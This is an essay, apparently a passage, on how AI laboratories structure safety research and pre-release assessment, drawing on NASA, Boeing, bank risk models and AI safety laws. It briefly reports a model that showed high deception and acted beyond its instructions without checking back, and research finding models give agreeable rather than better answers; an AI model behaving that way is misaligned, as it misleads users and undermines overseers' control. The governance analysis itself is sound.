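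"Kate", who had worked at several companies, got results by avoiding the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offering to help make a better product. This is a good tactic for faults that make a product worse, but it is harder to use when research finds that the company should not build the product. Several people described cases where the right answer was to leave AI out of the feature altogether.

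Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, many of whom refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so those who agreed may not be typical. Most participants reviewed products for fairness, which is closer to release assessment than to exploratory research. Their accounts of launches and reorganizations probably apply well to frontier laboratories. Their dependence on product managers applies less well, because a researcher studying future models needs computing power and uninterrupted time more than a product manager's consent. Staff outside ethics teams face similar problems. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of people who attack generative AI systems to find their faults, reports that competing priorities and resource allocation affected how well they could do this work.

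### What researchers gain

Access is the strongest argument for putting exploratory researchers among the people who build models. A researcher inside the training team can share its computing power, try an idea on a half-trained model, or ask a colleague why an odd result appeared. Some questions can't be studied anywhere else. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) points out that only the companies have full records of how people use their models, reports of safety incidents, and fine-tuning data.

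Strauss and colleagues also found that other researchers cite company work far more often than university work. Between January 2020 and March 2025, papers on generative AI from five companies averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for papers from six leading American universities. After adjusting for subject, company papers had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most cited 1%. Some of this gap is due to the companies' fame, but access to the best models probably contributes too.

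Working near a product also gives researchers real problems to study. Anthropic's interpretability researchers turned to nearer-term work partly because Claude had misbehaved in ways that needed explaining. Researchers can check their explanation of a real failure against logs, which makes it harder to settle on a convenient solution than when the failure is imagined.

Useful results can also reach the model sooner, and a safety method protects nobody until it is adopted. Strauss and colleagues credit applied alignment work, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, with helping to bring OpenAI's and Anthropic's products to prominence. The same line of work suggests that a company with a product to sell can, at least sometimes, publish faults in its own methods. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma, who later led Anthropic's safeguards research, and his colleagues reported that models often gave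 agreeable answers instead of better ones, probably because human raters favored agreeable answers.

### March's simulation

March supported his argument with a simple computer model. In the model, reality consists of 30 facts, each set at random to 1 or −1. An organization has 50 members, and each holds a belief about every fact, which can be 1, −1, or 0 for no opinion. The organization also has an official set of beliefs, which March calls its code, and these all start at 0.

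Members and the code then learn from each other in every period. Where the code contains a belief about a fact and a member disagrees, the member adopts the code's belief with probability *p*₁, the rate of socialization. The code learns from members who are right about more facts than it is. If most of these better-informed members disagree with the code on a fact, the chance that the code stays unchanged on that fact is (1 − *p*₂)^*k*, where *p*₂ is the code's learning rate and *k* is the number of them who disagree minus the number who agree. If *p*₂ is 0.5 and *k* is 3, that chance is one in eight.

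In March's simulation, everyone eventually agrees, rightly or wrongly, and learning stops. He ran it 80 times for each setting and found that organizations ended up knowing more when their members adopted the official view slowly. They did best when the official view changed quickly in response to members who were slow to adopt it. Only people who disagree with the official view can improve it, and fast socialization removes their disagreement before it can do so.

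Embedding safety researchers in a product team socializes them quickly. They will come to share the team's sense of what matters, and much of it will be right, but they will also become less likely to notice what the whole team has missed. In March's terms, a laboratory should want its leaders to learn quickly from these researchers without turning them into ordinary members of the team.

A group that mixed slow and fast learners also did better than a uniform group with the same average learning rate. But the slow learners contributed most of the new knowledge while the fast learners got most of the benefit, so no individual had a reason to learn slowly. A researcher seeking promotion has similarly little incentive to keep her distance from the product's goals.

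The simulation can explain how learning stalls at AI laboratories, but it can't predict how much any laboratory would lose. It also leaves out the hardest part of safety research, which is working out whose judgment to trust. March's organization never observes reality directly, but it can always tell which members know more than it does. A laboratory doesn't know which of its staff are better informed, particularly about how models that nobody has built would behave. It is quite likely to give more credit to people whose predictions it can check by the next launch, which would make exploration even more vulnerable than in the simulation.

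March's results on turnover are less discouraging for companies whose researchers keep leaving. When he let each fact change with a 2% chance per period, the code of an organization with fixed membership improved at first, then slowly became so outdated that it was no better than guesswork. Replacing about a tenth of the members each period prevented this, because newcomers brought different beliefs. But March chose his newcomers at random, and a company that hires people who already agree with it would lose much of the advantage. His code also retains everything that departing members taught it, whereas James the intern could not find out what his predecessors had tried.

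### Separate units with a link at the top

Business researchers have looked for ways to keep exploration separate without isolating it. In *The Ambidextrous Organization*, O'Reilly and Tushman (2004) studied 35 attempts at a breakthrough product or service by 15 business units in nine industries. They counted an attempt as successful if it did well commercially or the company applied what it had learned.

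| How the company organized the attempt | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the existing departments | 7 | A quarter |
| A cross-functional team outside the usual management hierarchy | 9 | None |
| An independent unit without support from the main business | 4 | None |
| A separate unit whose leader belonged to the senior management structure | 15 | More than 90% |

O'Reilly and Tushman call the last design "ambidextrous". The separate unit has its own staff, methods and culture, while senior executives make sure it gets money and expertise from the rest of the company. Eight attempts switched to this design after starting with another, and seven then improved substantially. Three switched away from it, and two of those got much worse.

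Their account of *USA Today*'s online service resembles the history of Superalignment. In 1995 the newspaper set up the service on a separate floor, hired its staff from outside and let it operate independently. The head of the service sat on the executive team, but the other executives regarded it as a rival and had little reason to help. The service ran short of cash and began to lose good people. In 2000 the publisher kept the online staff separate but brought their leaders closer to the newspaper's. He had the heads of the units meet daily and tied executives' bonuses to growth across all the units. He also let go of several senior executives who did not support the plan.

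Superalignment similarly had autonomy and a powerful leader, but the managers who controlled computing power had other priorities. *USA Today*'s experience suggests that OpenAI could have kept the team separate and made those managers answerable for its results, rather than merging it into research or leaving it without support. OpenAI's merger of July 2026 put a single executive over both safety and research, which is the part of the ambidextrous design that Superalignment lacked. The other half of the design is for the safety teams to have their own budgets and timetables, and it is unknown whether the teams under her do.

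The success rates call for caution. A quarter of seven attempts is only one or two successes. Companies don't choose structures at random, and one with good executives may choose a better structure and also run its projects better. Companies also tend to reorganize when a project is doing badly, and some of those projects would have recovered anyway. Most importantly, "success" in this research usually meant something the company could sell. It is less clear that senior executives would nurture an alignment unit whose work might find a fault that stops a sale.

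O'Reilly and Tushman also report an exception. When a new product was a direct substitute for an existing one, developing it inside the ordinary departments succeeded as often as using the ambidextrous design. Some alignment research, such as work on a better replacement for today's training methods, fits this exception and can probably thrive beside the engineers who will use it. The exception does not cover research on models several generations away, which has no existing product to replace.

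### Who controls the research budget

Another group of studies is about who funds a company's research. They call research centralized if the lab heads report to corporate management, and decentralized if they report to the managers of product or regional divisions. Argyres and Silverman (2004), in *R&D, organization structure, and the development of corporate technological knowledge*, argued that centralized research would have a larger and broader effect on later technology, and patent citations supported this. *The Organization of R&D in American Corporations*, which used data on 1,290 listed companies and nearly 595,000 patents, also describes centralized research as broader and more scientific. Divisional research has the advantage of responding to immediate business needs.

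Such comparisons can't show what happens when a company changes its structure. Argyres, Rios and Silverman (2019), in *Organizational Change and the Dynamics of Innovation*, therefore followed 96 research-intensive American companies that had reported each year how much of their research budget came from headquarters. They added other companies from the same industries for comparison, for a total of 670 over 20 years. They measured how broadly a patent mattered by how widely its citations from later patents were spread across technology classes, calculated as one minus the sum of each class's squared share of the citations. A patent cited only within one class scores 0, and one cited equally by four classes scores 0.75.

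A complete shift from divisional to central funding was associated with a rise of about 18% in this score. Inventors also began to patent with colleagues they had not worked with before, which seemed to account for roughly 13% to 18% of the broader results. The changes were gradual and became clear only after three or four years.

Decentralizing the research budget had no significant effect on breadth, though Argyres and colleagues had expected it to make research narrower. They suggest that divisional researchers may keep consulting their former colleagues for years after the structure changes. They also warn against reading much into the result, since only nine companies decentralized substantially. None of their figures can establish cause, because companies chose when to centralize or decentralize.

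The finding should still make critics of embedding more careful. If it applies to AI, a laboratory could move its exploratory researchers into product teams and see little harm at first, because the researchers would still have their old contacts and half-finished ideas. Executives would also take false comfort from the early results, which would look fine whether or not the move was wise. OpenAI changed the leadership or structure of its Preparedness work about once a year, and a company that reorganizes this often will rarely keep any structure long enough to learn its effects.

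These studies are most applicable to AI in what they show about budgets, because AI researchers also try to please whoever pays for their chips. They are a poor guide to outcomes, since a broad patent is not a safety result, and Argyres and colleagues note that broader research isn't necessarily better for a company. A manufacturer with a dozen divisions also differs from a laboratory where nearly everything depends on one family of models. Central research at such a laboratory can be organized around the next release, so reporting to a research executive does not guarantee any distance from the product.

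### Counting safety papers

If aligning teams with products displaces exploratory research, the loss should eventually show in what laboratories publish. Publication counts so far are inconclusive, and some point in an unexpected direction.

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six universities, and used language models to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. With credit divided among coauthors, about one in six company papers was on these topics, compared with one in eight university papers. The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment and model testing, and both subjects were growing quickly.

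Much less of the research examined what happens to people who use the products. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes uses and harms such as medicine, finance, misinformation or persuasion. The companies' share of the credit for work on misinformation came to about eight papers, compared with 53 for the universities. Six company papers covered behavior such as flattery and persuasion, and none examined addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them.

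If products set the research agenda, one might expect a different pattern, with plenty of research on products and little on alignment. Strauss and colleagues explain the pattern partly by commercial motives, since a study of harm to customers can bring lawsuits, and partly by the influence of people who worry more about future catastrophes than about present harm. Both explanations are plausible, and the count can't distinguish between them. It also doesn't show how much of the alignment work was exploratory, because the category includes both making the current model more helpful and studying whether a later one might deceive people.

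The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from Google DeepMind, whose generative AI publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. Strauss and colleagues connect the drop with competition and with DeepMind's change from a pure research laboratory into the home of the Gemini product. Their figures combine Google with DeepMind, so teams moving between them can't explain the drop. But Microsoft and several universities also published noticeably less over the same period, and the universities had no comparable product to protect. The figures also cover all generative AI papers, not only those on safety.

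A newer count, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (published online in January 2026), used a language model to classify 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 DeepMind papers by their titles. By this measure, the share of safety research was starting to look a little better at OpenAI and improving slightly at DeepMind. It had clearly been falling at Anthropic, which the author called the biggest surprise in the data.

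OpenAI had closed both Superalignment and AGI Readiness by then, while no comparable closure at Anthropic is known. The count makes disbanding teams look good for safety research, probably because a blog mostly reflects what a company wants to talk about. As the author notes, Anthropic may have done as much safety research as before while the people building products such as Claude Code announced more. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, so a single post can noticeably change the share for any one year. DeepMind's share could have risen because it held back more of its other papers. Safety researchers there told the author it had become harder to get resources or permission to publish.

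A company's name can appear on a paper when others did most of the work. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* examined about 2,300 safety papers and found Google DeepMind staff on 107, but DeepMind led only 42 of those. MATS, a fellowship program that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, led 48 papers. OpenAI appeared on 74 and Anthropic on 51. A laboratory could therefore stop much of its own exploratory work and still appear on papers for some time, as long as its staff kept advising people outside.

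No known study has counted a laboratory's safety output before and after a particular reorganization. A useful count would track individual researchers rather than companies. It could list what each of the roughly 25 members of Superalignment published in the two years before May 2024 and the two years after, and have readers who don't know the dates judge which papers were exploratory. Researchers at laboratories that did not reorganize their teams would serve as a comparison. This method would still miss projects that nobody proposed because they could not be finished between two launches.

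### An illustration: one project and six launches

A small calculation shows how the losses and gains of embedding can cancel out. The numbers are invented, and no laboratory supplied them.

If there is a launch every three months, the 18-month project has to survive six launches. If a manager in an embedded team has a 20% chance of ending the project at each launch, it has about a 26% chance of finishing (0.8⁶). If that risk is only 5% per launch in a separate team, the chance of finishing rises to about 74%.

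Now suppose the company adopts 80% of the embedded team's finished work, because colleagues know it and have helped shape it, but only 30% of the separate team's. Multiplying the chance that a project is finished by the chance that it is adopted gives about 21% for the embedded team and 22% for the separate one. The company gets almost the same amount of useful research from each, even though most of the embedded team's projects are never finished and most of the separate team's finished work is never adopted.

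The answer changes quickly with the length of the project:

| Launches during the project | Embedded: finished | Embedded: adopted | Separate: finished | Separate: adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 51% | 90% | 27% |
| 6 | 26% | 21% | 74% | 22% |
| 12 | 7% | 5% | 54% | 16% |

At these rates, embedding is much better for a short project, but a separate team is about three times as productive over twelve launches. Releasing models twice as often also moves a project down the table, even if its plan stays the same. OpenAI gave faster releases as a reason for bringing safety and research together, but they could equally be a reason to keep some exploratory work separate. More frequent launches may each be smaller and less disruptive, however. If each of twelve launches had a 10% chance of ending an embedded project, about 23% of such projects would finish and see use, slightly more than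 with six launches at 20%.

Small changes to the other rates matter just as much. If managers had a 15% rather than a 20% chance of ending the embedded project at each of six launches, its total would rise from 21% to 30%. If the company adopted half of the separate team's finished work, that team's total would be 37%. An executive could try for the first improvement without moving anyone by protecting some researchers' time inside the product team, or for the second by making product managers responsible for using the separate team's results.

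The calculation also overstates the separate team's total because it ignores the chance that the company closes the whole team, as happened to Superalignment in less than a year. If there were a one in four chance of closure during the project, and closure ended the work, the total would fall from 22% to about 17%. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the value of research that other laboratories use, and a separate team that publishes freely may do most of its good that way. It also treats all finished projects as equally valuable, although those that survive six launches in a product team may be the ones that never threatened the product.

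To replace the invented numbers, a laboratory would have to record how many projects of a year or more each team started, how many it stopped and why, and how many results were used in a model. It could publish the totals without revealing technical secrets. The reasons for stopping would be the hardest to trust, since the manager who ended a project for a launch would usually be the one recording the reason.

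## Who assesses a model before release: other industries, company commitments and law

Exploratory researchers mostly need product managers not to interfere. Someone who assesses a model for release may have to delay a launch run by the manager who sets her budget and promotions, so a reporting line that suits research can be wrong for assessment.

An assessment can go wrong even when everyone involved is honest. Many test results are ambiguous, and a tester under pressure can rerun the tests a model failed but not the ones it passed. Each rerun may have a good technical reason, but together they bias the results toward launch.

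David Robinson cited nuclear plants and airports as models when he left OpenAI. The failures of NASA and Boeing are more useful comparisons because investigators examined who each organization's safety staff worked for.

### NASA's safety offices before Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. Insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck the left wing during launch. During the flight, managers decided that the strike was a maintenance problem before engineers had begun to analyze it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in *Report Volume I* (2003) that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

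NASA had reorganized its safety work after earlier disasters without changing who paid for it. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress made the agency set up separate safety offices, but their funding was tied to the programs they oversaw. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission recommended an independent office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created an office within months but did not give its head that authority, and the programs still paid for much of the safety work. Congress's auditors criticized the arrangement in 1990. In 2003 the board found it still in place, with the shuttle program "buying" safety services from NASA's centers, so its own budget helped determine how much oversight it got.

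One official at the Johnson Space Center in Houston held four roles, which made him answerable to the center, the shuttle program and headquarters. He advised the program on safety and ran a safety review for headquarters before each flight. The board observed that he was supposed to independently assess his own activities.

Safety staff also lacked the means to do their own detailed analysis. They could approve the engineers' work or argue against it in meetings where, the board wrote, "the other side almost always has more information and analytic capability". Nobody in the program's management was responsible for assessing how risks in different parts of the shuttle might combine, and since 2001 the program had required its contractor to analyze hazards only within each subsystem. Critics feared a similar gap at OpenAI after the disputed end of its Preparedness team.

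The board thought the shuttle program had effective safety practices on the shop floor. But it criticized the Kennedy Space Center for moving safety staff into the directorate that prepared shuttles for flight. In the board's view, this made the staff more dependent on the program, and quality inspectors might become too familiar with the work they were checking.

### The independent technical authority

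The board recommended an independent authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements. If a manager wanted to fly with a part outside its limits, the authority would decide whether to allow the exception. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, according to Warwick. The authority would also verify that a shuttle was ready to launch and decide which events counted as anomalies, Spaceflight Now reported. According to NASA, the board insisted that the authority have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost". The board also recommended giving headquarters' safety office its own funding and direct authority over shuttle safety.

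The board's plan goes further than giving safety staff more influence, because anyone who wants to launch would have to persuade the authority. Advisers who think a launch is unsafe, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, have to persuade the person who wants to launch.

The board drew partly on the example of the US Navy, which separates authority over technical requirements from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. The Navy's nuclear ships had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The director of the Navy's reactor program serves for at least eight years, whereas each of the three heads of OpenAI's Preparedness team held the job for less than a year.

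The board also pointed to the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently verifies Air Force launches. Launches it was involved in failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. That comparison is suggestive at best, because the Air Force may also have used more proven rockets or spent more on each one. The Navy's record has other possible causes too, including intensive training and designs that change slowly. A frontier laboratory may have a new model every few weeks, so a technical authority there would find it harder to keep its requirements up to date.

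NASA gave its engineering and safety officials more independence afterwards. In 2006 its chief engineer and its head of safety recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might come loose again. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and Discovery returned safely. Their objection had still reached the top of the agency, and the public learned of it.

### Boeing before and after the 737 MAX crashes

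Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, delegates much of the checking to employees of the manufacturer. At Boeing, these employees represented the FAA, but the company selected, paid and managed them. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a US House committee later obtained, 39% of respondents perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

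The House committee also gave an example of how such divided loyalty can affect a finding. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Several of the employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency.

Boeing's other engineers had a similar problem because they reported mainly to the leaders of the airplane programs, who were responsible for cost and schedule, and had a weaker link to the company's chief engineer. In September 2019, on the advice of a board committee, Boeing decided that engineers would keep working on the airplane programs but report to the chief engineer, who reported to the chief executive. The employees who represented the FAA moved to a new safety organization, which reported to both the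 chief engineer and a new safety committee of the board.

These assessors were embedded but had a separate reporting line, an arrangement that no frontier laboratory has clearly adopted. In February 2024 a panel of experts told the FAA that the changes had given managers fewer opportunities to interfere with the assessors or retaliate against them. But managers could still retaliate, particularly through decisions about pay and furloughs.

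A month before the panel reported, the cover over an unused exit blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because factory workers had not reinstalled its bolts. That was a failure of manufacturing and record-keeping, so it is weak evidence about whether engineers were now freer to object to a design. But it shows that a company can improve one reporting line and still have a serious failure elsewhere.

### Three lines in a bank, and in a laboratory

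Banks commonly divide responsibility for risk into "three lines". The first line is the operating units, such as a trading desk, which manage the risks they take. The second is a separate risk-control department, which sets limits and monitors whether the units stay within them. The third is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board.

A trader who wants to exceed a limit has to ask the risk department, whose staff should not earn a bonus from the trade. If the staff always agree, the auditors should notice and tell the directors.

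*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) proposes that AI companies adopt this division, partly to close gaps in risk coverage. In a laboratory, the first line would include the researchers and engineers who build a model. The second would set the thresholds for dangerous abilities and challenge the test results. The third would check whether the company ran the tests it promised and whether anyone changed the thresholds as a model approached them.

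By this standard, OpenAI's merger of July 2026 blurred the separation between the first and second lines, because safety staff now report to an executive who is also responsible for research. The Safety Advisory Group might count as a second line, but leadership appoints its members, and some of them come from product and research. It is unclear who serves as the third line.

The model does not guarantee good oversight, since many banks had it before the 2008 financial crisis. Arndorfer and Minto, in a 2015 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, blamed its failures partly on second-line staff who were not independent enough and partly on staff who lacked the skills to challenge the traders. The lack of independence is an argument for separating reviewers from the people they review, but the lack of skills is the main argument against it.

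### What a separate assessor can miss

A frontier model is hard to test well without knowing how the company trained it. METR expected that its short test of OpenAI's o3 had understated the model's abilities. Even an independent assessor may underestimate a model in this way and approve it in good faith.

Product teams can also bypass or ignore a separate assessor. During the space shuttle Columbia's last flight, a team of engineers studied the foam strike and wanted photographs of the wing, but the managers running the mission thought pictures were unnecessary. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the team had the right experts but an unclear charter and little direct connection to those managers. The board called this lack of connection the most compelling reason for the poor communication.

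A safety office can make engineers less careful if they come to think that looking for danger is somebody else's job. The Navy's reactor program tries to avoid this by making safety a duty of the people who own the technical requirements, as well as of a separate office. The board also warned NASA not to assume that every additional layer of protection would help, because each one makes an organization more complicated.

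Outside evaluators are the most clearly independent of a launch manager, but they depend on the company for access. Korbak and colleagues worried that OpenAI might use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much narrower access.

OpenAI has since provided some evidence that assessors inside the research organization can stop a launch. On September 28, 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that, according to Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Jain's teams had been under a research executive since July. The Hugging Face breach had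 probably made it easier to decide against release.

The objections about knowledge and access are serious, but they don't justify making the assessor depend on the launch manager. NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle program for funding and still knew less than its engineers. Embedding assessors who report separately costs more, because the company needs people who are skilled enough to build models but spend their time checking them. A laboratory that can afford to train frontier models can probably afford this, though it may struggle to find the people.

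### The powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest authority outside the launch chain. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object in return for commitments that included the committee's powers.

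Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the committee belongs to the nonprofit and effectively has the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend all the company's board meetings. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

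That last legal duty directly addresses product pressure, but the agreement imposes it only on directors. A vice president who weighs a test result against a launch date has no such duty, and the directors may never hear of the result.

OpenAI's nonprofit must tell California in advance about any material change to the committee's authority. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists similar commitments and a right to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". That phrase usually refers to boards, shares and voting rights, so it probably does not cover merging a safety team into research. Neither state required OpenAI to keep any staff team. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, planned to monitor the company every quarter and told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she would sue if necessary.

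The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that criticized the restructuring, quoted this testimony as an encouraging sign but noted that the public does not know when the committee intervened or why.

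The campaign was more concerned that it found no public evidence of staff dedicated to helping the committee. The committee's members are part-time directors who rely on information from the company they oversee. They are more independent than NASA's safety officials were, but may be even less able to do their own analysis.

Under the California agreement, the company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could therefore probably get its own testers without a new law. But almost all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so they might be reluctant to press the company for them.

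### Paul Christiano's appointment

The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, has confirmed Paul Christiano's appointment to its board and the committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described him as joining the boards of both the company and the nonprofit, but the foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He therefore seems to qualify as the second director serving only on the nonprofit's board, whom OpenAI had promised to have by late October 2026.

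He has also been a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The foundation said that in this role he would recuse himself from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He called these subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His appointment improves the committee's ability to ask technical questions. But one more part-time director can't replace a testing staff, and he will still depend on employees being willing to bring him bad news.

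### What the laws require inside a company

The European Union's code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the new Illinois law all affect how laboratories manage risk, but none requires a company to keep a particular safety team or to announce publicly that it has closed one.

The EU code for general-purpose AI comes closest to regulating the reporting line. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that accept that chapter commit to assigning clear responsibility for overseeing severe risks, managing them, monitoring that work and checking that it is adequate. This is close to the three-lines model. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.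 Such a rule could have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2023, although the team would still have had to argue about what counted as enough.

Under the code, a company can presume that it has assigned responsibilities properly if, among other things, the senior executive who supports and monitors risk management is not also responsible for core business such as research or product development. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, would presumably not qualify. OpenAI may have given this task to someone else, and it can also try to show compliance another way, because the code does not require this separation.

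Signatories must keep an up-to-date safety framework that describes how they allocate these responsibilities, and must give it to the EU's AI Office. Regulators might therefore learn of a reorganization that changed who was responsible for a risk, but the public might not, because companies need to publish only a summary of the framework, and only where that is necessary to reduce the risks.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover, among other subjects, the internal governance practices they use to carry out their safety procedures, but companies can choose their own governance structure. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. If a framework made a named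 team responsible for release assessment, closing that team would probably force the company to publish a change. The rule therefore gives companies a reason not to name a team.

OpenAI wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework for these purposes in May 2026. Not For Private Gain called it a weaker version of the voluntary Preparedness Framework. According to the advocates, the new framework largely covers models that OpenAI releases to others, while the Preparedness Framework also covers those it uses internally. They also say it leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. If they are right, OpenAI may be able to weaken some of its internal checks without violating the framework that SB 53 obliges it to follow.

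SB 53 may protect individual assessors better than it protects their teams. It forbids retaliation against employees who are responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks and who report a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and regularly inform their directors of the reports. A tester whose manager suppresses a finding therefore has a legal way to bypass that manager, though using it takes more courage than sending a routine report.

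New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and, as amended, closely follows the California law. Large developers will have to publish a framework that describes their internal governance, but the state does not prescribe a reporting line. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline could expose the results of a bad reorganization sooner, but not the reorganization itself.

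An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Auditors could discover that a company had assigned a duty to a team that no longer existed, but they would be less useful if they only compared the company's conduct with a framework that never mentioned the team. Because the audits are annual, a laboratory could release several models before an auditor found that nobody had properly assessed the first.
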